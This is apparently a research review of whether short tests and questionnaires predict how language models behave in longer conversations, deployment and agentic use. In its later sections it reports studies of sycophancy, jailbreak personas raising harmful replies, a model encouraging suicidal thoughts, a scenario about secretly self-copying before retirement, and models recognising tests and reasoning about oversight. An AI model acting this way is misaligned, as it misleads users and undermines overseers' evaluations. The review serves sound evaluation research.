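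Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable and then checked whether they could detect the persona from the models' self-reports and behavior. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 52. An increase of one standard deviation in sycophancy, which agreeableness predicts in people, multiplied those odds by 1.03. These figures are for one way of writing the persona, and another way had a modest effect on sycophancy. A persona with strong self-control had no detectable effect on risk-taking in the card task.

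Song and colleagues used personas such as an elderly or a left-wing person, and compared the resulting changes in values with real differences between groups in a large European survey. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement averaged 0.60 for the longer values questionnaire. The personas also changed the replies to everyday queries, but those changes were almost unrelated to the survey differences, with an average similarity of −0.03.

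In experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, personas mostly made models' self-reports more consistent from one conversation to the next. They didn't make behaviour match self-reports in any of the nine models that had lacked a clear match. For honesty, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

Serapio-García and colleagues found that personas changed the text that models wrote. This may not contradict the results above, because writing in character is a different task from making a choice. A model told to be outgoing can easily write a cheerful post, but the same instruction may not affect how many cards it turns over or whose opinion it accepts. Questionnaires may therefore predict a customised chatbot's tone better than its decisions.

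### How close the tests come to real use

The five studies measured behaviour in quite different ways, and they also differ in what they compared.

| Study | Behaviour | Type of criterion | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Cards, associations, honesty, sycophancy | Laboratory tasks | Mainly runs of the same model |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | The same four tasks | Laboratory tasks | Mainly runs of the same model |
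| Jung and colleagues | Letters, housing recommendations, advice | Realistic requests | 16 models |
| Song and colleagues | Probability of ready-made answers | Real and realistic queries | Values or traits within one model |
| Contreras | Free replies to 20 prompts | Realistic queries | 25 models |

None of these studies used a deployment log to measure what models do. Song and colleagues' inputs were the closest to real use, because some of their queries came from real chatbot conversations. But they scored each model on five ready-made answers per query, which the model might rarely or never write itself. To check this, they had each model write ten replies of its own to every query. The most probable ready-made answer typically ranked fourth in probability among all fifteen, so the answers were at least plausible. Contreras's outputs were the closest to real use, because the models replied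 freely and human raters judged the replies, but Contreras invented the prompts.

Broad questionnaires predicted poorly both in laboratory tasks and outside the laboratory, so the tasks can't be the only reason for the poor results. Questions about a specific behaviour have so far been tested only in the laboratory. For example, nobody seems to have asked models how often they refuse harmless requests and then counted refusals in real conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues note that their tasks were single exchanges, whereas real use involves long conversations, tools and retrieved documents. If a short personality questionnaire can cut sycophancy from 55% to 17%, the other text in a real conversation could easily change it as much.

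## Do short answers predict longer ones?

Questionnaires rely on a model's description of itself. Other short tests record its behaviour directly, such as whether it continues a sentence with "he" or "she", gets a fact right, or takes one side in a political dispute. Users meet the same behaviours in longer replies, and researchers have compared short and long replies for gender stereotypes, factual accuracy and political opinions. Researchers wrote or assembled all the prompts for the longer replies, so these studies test whether short replies predict long ones, but not whether the results hold in deployment.

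### Gender in sentences and stories

Lum and colleagues ran the "accountant is" test with 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. They added up the probabilities of 11 male words and of 11 female words, then rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. For example, if the male words have a total probability of 0.009 after "carpenter is" and the female words 0.001, the male share is 0.9 and the female share is 0.1. The other 99% of the probability, on words such as "a", is not counted. A score can therefore depend on very small probabilities, a problem Pecher and colleagues also found with minimal classification prompts.

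From the male share p_m and the female share p_f, Lum and colleagues calculated three scores, each an average over the O occupations:

neutrality = (1/O) Σ |p_m − p_f|

skew = (1/O) Σ (p_m − p_f)

stereotype = (1/O) Σ (p_s − p_a)

Here p_s is the share of the gender that holds most of the jobs in that occupation, and p_a is the share of the other gender. If the male shares are 0.9 for carpenters, 0.3 for nurses and 0.6 for librarians, the male share minus the female share is 0.8, −0.4 and 0.2. Skew is 0.20. Neutrality is 0.47, and despite the name, a higher score means the model is less neutral. The stereotype score is 0.33, which is lower than neutrality because the result for librarians goes against the stereotype.

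For every occupation, the models then wrote three longer pieces, which were a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job (up to 1,000 tokens), a profile of a fictional person who does the job and uses some product (150 tokens), and a simple paragraph for an English learner about someone who does the job (100 tokens). Each model wrote 30 or 64 replies per task and occupation. A reply counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and otherwise as female. The proportions of male and female replies replaced p_m and p_f in the formulas.

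Nine models did the longer tasks: three sizes of Llama 2, four sizes of Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral. Lum and colleagues could not get word probabilities for GPT-4 and Mixtral, so the comparison between the short test and the longer tasks covers only the other seven. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
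| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12, and none of the nine is statistically significant. Choosing a model by the short test also worked no better than chance. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model looked least biased on all three short scores but was least biased on only three of the nine longer ones, which is what a random choice would achieve on average. Choosing among all seven models by the short test failed in all nine attempts, which would happen about a quarter of the time with random choices.

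In the test of choosing a model, Lum and colleagues counted the lowest skew or stereotype score as the least biased, even if it was negative. A model that wrote only about women would have a skew of −1 and would therefore rank as the least biased. The correlations don't have this problem, but they are based on only seven models, so even the highest (0.57) has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9.

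### The same test within one model

The results are different when the question is which occupations a model treats as male or female. For the three Llama 2 models, Lum and colleagues wrote ten versions of the short prompt and ten of each longer one. The next table shows how well the ranking of the 40 occupations by skew carried over from the short prompt to the longer ones, using averages over the ten versions.

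| Llama 2 model | Bedtime stories | Personas | Language exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 13 billion | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 70 billion | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

All nine correlations are statistically significant, since with 40 occupations any correlation above about 0.31 is. Construction workers and carpenters were among the most male occupations in both formats, and housekeepers and receptionists among the most female. The short test exaggerated how female the most female occupations were.

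Lum and colleagues describe the correlations across occupations as mostly close to zero. Their description covers all three scores and some mixed comparisons, in which one side used a single wording and the other used the average of ten. For skew, the mixed comparisons gave correlations between −0.38 and 0.26. These values are hard to explain, since each average includes the original wording, and they are a reason to treat the table with some caution.

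Correlations for the stereotype score are harder to interpret, ranging from −0.65 for bedtime stories to 0.89 for personas. A general tendency to favour one gender could produce both results. Suppose the short test gives male shares of 60% for nurses and 90% for carpenters, while the stories give 10% and 40%. Both formats rank carpenters as more male than nurses, by 30 points. But carpenters have the higher stereotype score in the short test (0.8 against −0.2 for nurses), and the two scores are swapped in the stories. The stereotype ranking reverses only because the short test favours men overall and the stories favour women. If both formats favour the same gender, this effect inflates the correlation.

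### Realistic tasks that disagree

The longer tasks hardly agreed with one another on how the models ranked. Averaged over the three scores, the rank correlation across models was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises. These correlations should have been higher if the short test failed to rank the models because it is so artificial.

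Random variation between replies is probably a minor cause, because with 30 replies for each of 40 occupations, the standard error of a skew score is at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. The tasks may draw out different habits. For example, the persona prompt asks for the person's gender outright, which might lead a model to vary it, whereas in a story the pronoun comes up in passing.

A short test can't closely predict every task if the tasks are unrelated. If results on three tasks are uncorrelated, the squares of a test's correlations with them can't add up to more than 1. A test equally related to all three would therefore correlate with each at no more than √(1/3), or about 0.58. A score for "gender bias in realistic use" would have to average over tasks, so it would depend on which tasks were included. A publisher of children's books and a company that writes language courses may need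 different tests.

The evidence is limited to gender bias, with only two genders, in models that are now old. The longer tasks are only somewhat closer to real use than short prompts like "carpenter is". Lum and colleagues say they did not validate the tasks for realism, and a teacher should not rely on them alone to choose a model. They recommend building future tests from logs of real conversations.

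### One fact alone and five together

Factual answers can be marked right or wrong whether they are short or long. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 600 Wikipedia topics, half among the most viewed in their categories and half among the least. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five questions on each topic and one longer request that covered all five, and people checked and corrected the questions. On the Punic Wars, for example, the questions included when the first war took place and who the famous Carthaginian general was. Each model answered the 3,000 questions one at a time and the 600 longer requests separately, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked every fact as right or wrong.

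A fact counted as aligned if the model got it right both times or wrong both times, even if the two wrong answers were different. Nearly every model had an alignment of 73% to 78%. Much of this agreement would occur even if short answers didn't predict longer ones, so it is weaker support for short factual tests than it seems.

Take a model that gets 40% of the facts right when asked alone and 35% right in the longer replies, and suppose that the two results have nothing to do with each other. It will get 0.40 × 0.35 = 14% right both times and 0.60 × 0.65 = 39% wrong both times. The results agree in 53% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

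κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. This model's observed agreement is 75% and its chance agreement is 53%, so its kappa is (0.75 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or 0.47. The short answer is informative but far from decisive. When the model gets a fact right in the short answer, it also gets it right in the longer reply 62.5% of the time, compared with about 17% when the short answer is wrong.

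Raw alignment counts facts a model gets wrong in both formats the same as facts it gets right in both, so Obaid ul Islam and colleagues added a signed score. It gives +1 to a fact that is right in both formats, −1 to one that is wrong in both, and 0 to the rest. The averages were all negative, from −0.01 to −0.51, and they call this their most critical finding. But the signed score for any fact equals the number of right answers (0, 1 or 2) minus 1. The average is therefore the sum of the two accuracies minus 1, which doesn't measure how far the formats agree. A score of −0.51 means only that the model's accuracy averaged 24.5% across the two formats.

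The signed scores can still be used to estimate chance agreement between the two formats. If accuracy was about the same in both, chance would produce 50% agreement for the most accurate model and 63% for the least accurate. With raw agreement of 75%, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.50 for the first model and 0.32 for the second. The paper treats the nearly constant raw agreement as an intrinsic property of modern models, but it may hide differences between them.

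Grading errors, by contrast, lower the measured agreement. Gemini's marks matched a human's for 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the facts in longer ones. If every mismatch was Gemini's mistake, and mistakes in the two formats were independent, about 12% of the pairs would disagree even for a perfectly consistent model. The true agreement could then be about 83%, rather than the measured 75%.

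### Why the longer replies had more errors

Almost every model did worse in the longer format, so a test with isolated questions would overstate how accurate models are in longer answers. Accuracy also fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact in the request to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several demands at once puts a growing load on the model.

Part of the fall may be due to later questions being harder. The model that wrote the questions also chose their order and may have started with the most basic fact. Most of the tested models got only 30% to 50% of isolated questions right, so 51.3% is surprisingly high for the first fact in a longer reply, unless the first questions were easier than average. Shuffling the five questions would show how much position matters by itself.

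Right and wrong answers also came in runs. Accuracy on the next fact was 57% after four right answers in a row and 24% after three wrong ones. The paper interprets this as momentum, with each answer affecting the next. The same pattern would appear if models knew some topics better than others. Suppose a model gets 80% of the facts right on half of the topics and 10% on the other half. After four right answers, the topic is almost certainly one the model knows well, so the next answer has about an 80% chance of being right, even if the earlier answers have no influence on it.

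One further experiment hints at why some facts carry over between formats. The researchers switched off internal components of four small Qwen models one at a time to see which ones mattered for an answer. The components that mattered in each format overlapped more when a model got a fact right in both formats than when it got the fact right in only one (0.32 against 0.27, where 1 is complete overlap). Using measures of this kind, the researchers could predict whether a model got a fact right in both formats or only one in up to 78% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

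Larger models would get more of these facts right in both formats, so the exact percentages are unlikely to apply to the assistants most people use now. The longer requests were also more like filling in a form with five boxes than ordinary writing. A model that writes freely about the Punic Wars can leave out a date it might get wrong, so its text might be more accurate than these results suggest.

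### Political opinions as choices and as text

Many political tests give a model a statement and a fixed set of answers. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, object that people rarely use chat assistants this way. They collected real requests for writing help and removed the subject from each, which left 3,916 templates such as "write a blog about". They combined these with neutral, positive and negative versions of 212 political issues to make 2.49 million prompts. Even with neutral wording, each of the eight models had a majority stance on at least 70% of the issues, although for many issues that stance was neutral or ambivalent.

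IssueBench has no multiple-choice questions to compare with, but *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used 1,000 of IssueBench's neutral writing requests as the realistic part of a test for authoritarian attitudes. A judge model checked whether each resulting text endorsed authoritarian views. *AuAu* compared the results with three shorter tests. In the first, models rated their agreement with questionnaire statements, such as that the country needs law and order more than further civil rights. In the second, they responded to the same statements in their own words, and three other models judged whether the responses expressed agreement. The third described concrete situations and offered five courses of action. The table shows how well each short test predicted the share of authoritarian texts across 14 models.

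| Short test | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Statements with fixed answers | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |
| Same statements, free answers | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| Situations with fixed actions | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |

The fixed answers predicted nothing, as in most of the questionnaire studies. Letting the model answer in its own words seems to have helped a lot. Some of that gain could come from the judging, since versions of the same model, Gemma 4, helped judge the free answers and judged the writing. But the judging can't explain all of it, because the test with situations needed no judge and did nearly as well. That test also used fixed options, so they are not necessarily the problem, and asking about something concrete may be enough. All of this is tentative, because the intervals are wide enough that the three tests could be equally good.

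Even the better short tests gave a poor idea of how often the behaviour occurs. The estimated rate of authoritarian responses ranged from 15% to 79% across models in the free answers, but never exceeded 8% in the writing task. These estimates are heavily corrected for the judges' mistakes, since the judges of the free answers caught only 38% of the authoritarian ones. When Einwiller and colleagues tried to predict the rate in the writing task from all three short tests together, the typical error was 1.3 percentage points, which is large when most of the rates are only a few per cent.

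A second comparison, from *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026), covers individual opinions within one model. Gemma 3 12B was given posts by politicians from ten countries. For each post, it answered five versions of a multiple-choice question about its position, then wrote a reply to the politician and a comment to go with the quoted post. In the 1,460 cases where at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed, the multiple-choice position matched the reply 59.8% of the time and the comment 55.4% of the time. The reply and the comment seem to have matched each other more often (75.8%), though the paper's description of that figure is muddled.

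These percentages are not corrected for chance either. If both formats produced 60% support, 25% opposition and 15% neutral answers, they would agree in 44.5% of cases by chance, and a match of 59.8% would give a kappa of only 0.28. Two people examined 30 of the disagreements and found three wrong labels from the judge model and 22 positions that were weak or hedged. A fixed option removes the hedging, so a weak position may come out as support in one format and opposition in another.

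Sensitivity to loaded language carried over better. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about the same issue in the vocabulary of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", or with premises that favoured one side, and collected both multiple-choice and free-text answers. In every model and both formats, the answers moved towards the side the wording suggested. On a five-point scale, the average gap was 0.74 points for vocabulary and 1.14 for premises. The premise result is harder to interpret because the multiple-choice version measured agreement with the slanted statement itself. A short test can apparently show that a model's opinions shift with the user's language, and in which direction.

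### Which political test is the realistic one?

Short political tests can give contradictory results. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), 66 models answered a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions and voted on real referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire, but their votes were closest to those of centrist parties. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. That could reflect a bias against change or a habit of answering "no".

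Even with more realistic prompts, a test's results can depend on how the prompts are written. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared two kinds. One was made by filling templates like those in IssueBench with a phrase for each topic. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other as complete prompts modelled on real ones, and human raters found these about as realistic as prompts from chat logs. Both sets covered six topics and were meant to include neutral prompts. Three judge models placed the replies of GPT 5.4 mini on a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 is neutral. When the prompts were meant to be neutral, the replies were on average 0.48 points from 0 with templates and 0.07 with the model-written prompts.

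Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for most of the gap. To fit every template, the neutral phrase for climate had to be something like "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which already implies that a response is needed. Answers to information requests with this phrase leaned 1.63 points towards urgent action, compared with 0.39 for the model-written requests. A tester could easily mistake the phrase's slant for the model's opinion.

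The type of request mattered too. When a model-written prompt was slanted against urgent climate action, GPT 5.4 mini leaned a full point in that direction if the user asked for help with writing, but stayed close to neutral if the user asked for information or an opinion. Chalkidis points out that the writing task mostly measures whether a model follows instructions. As with gender, then, different tests of longer replies give different results, and Einwiller and colleagues might have found different correlations if their realistic task had asked for advice.

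### What carried over from short to long

Across all three subjects, short answers predicted differences between items within one model better than differences between models. An occupation that a Llama 2 model treated as male after "is" tended to be male in its stories, and a fact that a model got right when asked alone was more likely to be right when it was one of five. But Lum and colleagues could not use short answers to rank models by bias in longer ones, and fixed answers to a questionnaire could not be used to rank models by authoritarianism. Short answers were worst at predicting rates. Models looked somewhat more accurate on isolated questions than they were in longer replies, and the authoritarianism questionnaire overstated the problem many times over.

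The reason may be the one Hedge and colleagues gave for the Stroop task, that an effect nearly everyone shows is a poor way to tell people apart. Carpenters and housekeepers differ enormously in the text that models learn from, but models trained on similar text may differ very little from each other. In political writing, Röttger and colleagues found that the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between two models' stances was at most 0.02, where 0 means identical. Models that similar are hard to rank even with a good short test. Two of the short tests in the authoritarianism study could rank models, perhaps because three of the models (Grok 4.1, EuroLLM and GigaChat) scored well above the rest.

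## What does a real conversation contain that a short prompt leaves out?

Even the longer tests of gender bias, factual accuracy and political opinion mostly consisted of one prompt and one reply. A real conversation often has earlier turns, a system prompt and a user with a particular purpose. The model may also have tools that let it act. A test may also look so unlike ordinary use that the model can recognise it as a test. Researchers have measured these differences one at a time, mostly in simulated conversations.

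### Earlier turns and accuracy

In a real conversation, a model's input includes its own earlier replies, so a wrong guess in the second turn becomes part of the input to the third.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how 15 models perform when instructions arrive in pieces. They split up instructions from standard tests of programming, arithmetic and four other tasks. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when Jay will have 60. In the split version, another model plays the user. It first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then reveals the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers when it has only the hourly rate and the target of 60 will give three hours. After the message about melting, it has to change its answer to five hours, because Jay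 gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

Laban and colleagues found that average performance fell from 90% when models received the complete instruction at once to 65% when it was split across turns. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations. It occurred even though the split version allowed several attempts, since the conversation ended only when the model answered correctly or the user had nothing left to reveal. Models wrote long replies, answered too early, made wrong assumptions about missing details and then relied too heavily on their earlier attempts.

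Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues define aptitude as a model's performance in its best runs, and unreliability as the gap between its best and worst runs. Models with higher aptitude were also more reliable when they received complete instructions, but every model was very unreliable when the instructions were split. A high score on complete prompts therefore shows what a model can do when a conversation goes well, but not how often that will happen.

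Newer models still have the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss ranged from 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.22 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 did best with complete instructions but lost more than Luna. The loss was large for database queries and calls to software tools, and small for summaries.

To find out how much of this loss came from the models' own words, Li and colleagues kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged." and had the model write its final reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which recovers only about 15% of the average loss. The effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.22 for tool calls and fell by 0.13 for code, probably because the replacement removes useful work along with mistakes. In tasks with a right answer,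 51% of the failed conversations became successful and 15% of the successful ones failed.

Some of these reversals may be chance, since models don't always give the same answer twice, even at temperature 0. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time, then repeated 60 of the replacements that had made the most difference. Only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. But shortening the text doesn't explain the average effect on its own. In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the original replies with filler of the same length raised scores by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word.

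Models seem to keep the ability that a complete prompt measures, even when they do worse in a conversation that splits the prompt across several turns. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models misread what the user wants. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to reach 92% to 100% of their single-prompt performance in these split conversations. If training can change the loss this much, no fixed deduction can convert a short-test score into a conversation score.

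Real conversations also tend to be less demanding than instructions split across turns. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave four models all or part of the history of conversations from WildChat and ShareLM, two public collections of chat logs, and had GPT-5 judge their replies. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, and sometimes better. The last exchange alone was often enough.

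Huang and colleagues also found that 36.4% of users' follow-up messages made sense without the earlier conversation, as the prompts in a short test do. Deleting the whole history still made the replies much worse overall. History can also affect a reply that doesn't need it. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later wanted to use t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting from its earlier code that caused a bug, but it got the new version right when it couldn't see that code.

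### Changes in character and opinion

Long conversations can also change how a model behaves towards the user. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to track this in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions as itself and in 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. Lu and colleagues then subtracted the model's average activations in the roles from its average activations as itself. The difference is a direction, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

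Three stronger models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with coding and writing. They moved much further from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models, whichever model played the user. In one case, Llama ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts in a distressed simulated user.

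Whether this drift needs many turns is less clear. Lu and colleagues used an embedding of each user message to predict the position of the next reply. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a reply's position depends most on the latest message. If so, a short test with the right kind of message could reveal much of the drift without the 14 turns before it.

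However, the messages came from four very different areas, and an embedding easily distinguishes a question about code from a message about grief. Much of the 53% to 77% may just reflect differences between areas. Sending the last message of each conversation on its own would be a more direct test.

Drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured drift in rewriting tasks and in a benchmark of simulated conversations, and found that it settled around a stable level instead of continuing to grow. Reminding the model of its goal lowered that level. A test with a moderate number of turns might therefore be enough for tasks like these.

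A model's stated opinions can change a lot over a long conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on safety questions and moral dilemmas, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its answer in 54.7% of cases. Models also changed their answers when nobody was trying to persuade them. Grok 4, for example, changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after reading long political texts. Some answers would change at random between two askings, but probably few of GPT-5's, since it changed only 1.7% of its political answers after doing research on the web.

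### System prompts and users' purposes

Short tests often leave the system prompt empty, but operators of real products usually fill it in, and the role it gives a model can greatly change the replies. Lu and colleagues asked their three models harmful questions with and without a system prompt that described a character likely to comply. The share of harmful replies was 0.5% to 4.5% without the character and 65.3% to 88.5% with it. The character prompts came from a collection designed to break safety training, so ordinary operators' prompts should have much smaller effects.

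Lu and colleagues also tested all 275 of their roles, most of which had nothing to do with harm. The model answered an unrelated question in its role and then received a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the usual assistant character, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance explains only 15% to 27% of the variance. The content of the role also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

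*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used more ordinary context. For two weeks, 38 American students sent their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini, averaging 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, taken from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

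The models answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile (a summary of what the chats revealed about the student). The figures in the last two columns are approximate because each is the no-context rate plus an estimated change.

| Model | No context | Chat history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 42% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 38% | 69% |
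| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 86% | no clear change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | 77% | 89% |

Gemini was the least sycophantic model without context but ranked fourth out of five when given memory profiles. A company that uses a short test to choose a model for a product with memory could easily pick the wrong one.

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the student. GPT 4.1 Mini wrote all the replies in the chat histories, which also complicates those results because the other four models were continuing another model's conversation. Llama's rate rose by 15 points even after synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user. Llama also produced gibberish with 38% of the students' histories, and the researchers excluded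 those cases.

An average can hide effects that depend on the user. The students also rated how well explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving the models the chat history made no clear difference on average, but when a model could correctly infer a student's politics, its explanations moved towards the student's views by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

The user's task matters too. Chalkidis's political test found a much stronger slant when the user wanted help with writing than when the user wanted information. Operators can also change the system prompt while a model is in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. They mention system prompt updates as one possible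 reason.

### Tools and consequences

An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, software that gives the model information and tools and carries out its commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that answers to described scenarios don't show how an agent will act.

One short prompt tells a model that it works at an AI company and will be retired tomorrow, then asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent might find the same news in an email, among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy. No one would point out that it could copy itself, and it would have to carry out any copying step by step.

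The argument has roughly five steps:

1. Tests of this kind aim at broad tendencies such as safety. They can succeed only if a model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold, and if its behaviour in a few situations carries over to many others.
2. An agent receives longer and messier input than a questioned model. It can do far more than choose between the listed options, it gets feedback over many steps, and it has memory and planning aids.
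3. Differences like these change what models do.
4. There is no good reason to expect the answers to be accurate anyway. Either a description must put the model in the same internal state as the real situation, or the model must be able to predict its own behaviour and report it honestly.
5. Until someone shows that the answers predict behaviour, evaluators should therefore test agents in realistic situations.

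For the third step, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. In another study, safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. They also cite large gains in ability, such as a rise in success at an arithmetic game from about 7% to as much as 74% with a scaffold. Such gains show that agents can do more, but they are weaker evidence about what agents tend to do.

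Models get little training in predicting their own behaviour. A model's original training data can't include records of its behaviour, because the model doesn't exist yet, and later training does little to reward accurate self-prediction. A short description also fits many different situations, including rare ones where the model would behave badly. After special training, some models can predict simple features of their own replies, such as whether an answer will be an even number, but this doesn't extend to longer outputs. Even a model that could predict its behaviour might tell people what they want to hear. Humans have the same problem. In one study, people's answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas didn't predict their choices in a real one.

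The best reply is that prediction doesn't need either of the mechanisms in step 4. The same trained model produces both the answer and the action, so one tendency could affect both. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer can use a block test without any theory of why it works. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young dismiss this position as a bare assertion, but a good measured correlation would be evidence for it.

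Most of their evidence is about how often agents misbehave, so it doesn't show whether a chat test can rank the agents correctly. A chat test could badly overstate how safe the agents are and still rank them correctly, just as the invented Test P produced the right ranking despite getting the refusal rates wrong.

Geng and colleagues provide a little evidence on whether models' actions match their words. They asked models for their opinions and also gave them tasks in which the choice of tool implied an opinion, then compared the choices before and after the models debated or read a long text. The table shows how often each measure changed.

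| Model | Debate: stated view | Debate: action | Reading: stated view | Reading: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

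Both measures changed in every model, but the models whose words changed most weren't always the ones whose actions changed most. After reading, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.43, which could easily be chance with only six models. The rates also don't show whether a model changed its words and its actions on the same questions. And the tools were artificial, so the models' choices had no real consequences. These results support the reply only weakly, though they count against the idea that stated views are completely separate from actions.

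Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that the question is empirical. They allow that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat. They also suggest validating a test for agents by trying it on models trained to have a known dangerous tendency, in a range of scaffolds and situations.

It seems fair to ask people who use broad questionnaires to show that they predict behaviour in real use. In Jung and colleagues' study, questionnaires failed to predict even how models wrote reference letters, a task that requires no tools. The argument is weaker against short tests that record behaviour directly, such as whether a model refuses a harmful request, because they don't depend on a model's ability to predict its own behaviour. These tests still leave out the tools and the many steps of real use.

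### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use. A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked, it may reason about being tested without being asked, and it may act differently as a result. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

Most of the evidence is about whether models can tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. They scored the answers with the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The best of nine leading models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language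 Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the cues that Needham's group identified: the vocabulary of testing, tools for submitting an answer, and unusual formality.

A model could also do well on this task by recognising which model wrote a transcript, if different models wrote the tests and the real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) corrects for this confound, and its twelve judge models still scored above 0.75.

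Williams and colleagues avoided the confound by using GPT-5.2 throughout. They compared real ChatGPT conversations with six groups of traditional evaluations, including competition mathematics, coding tasks and tests for scheming or cheating. A separate GPT-5.2 detector classified each transcript as a test or real use. Two monitors checked the reasoning that the model wrote before its reply. One looked for signs that the model believed it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it would misbehave. The other looked for any reasoning about how people were overseeing the model, which the researchers call metagaming.

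| Measure | Traditional evaluations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model reasons that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

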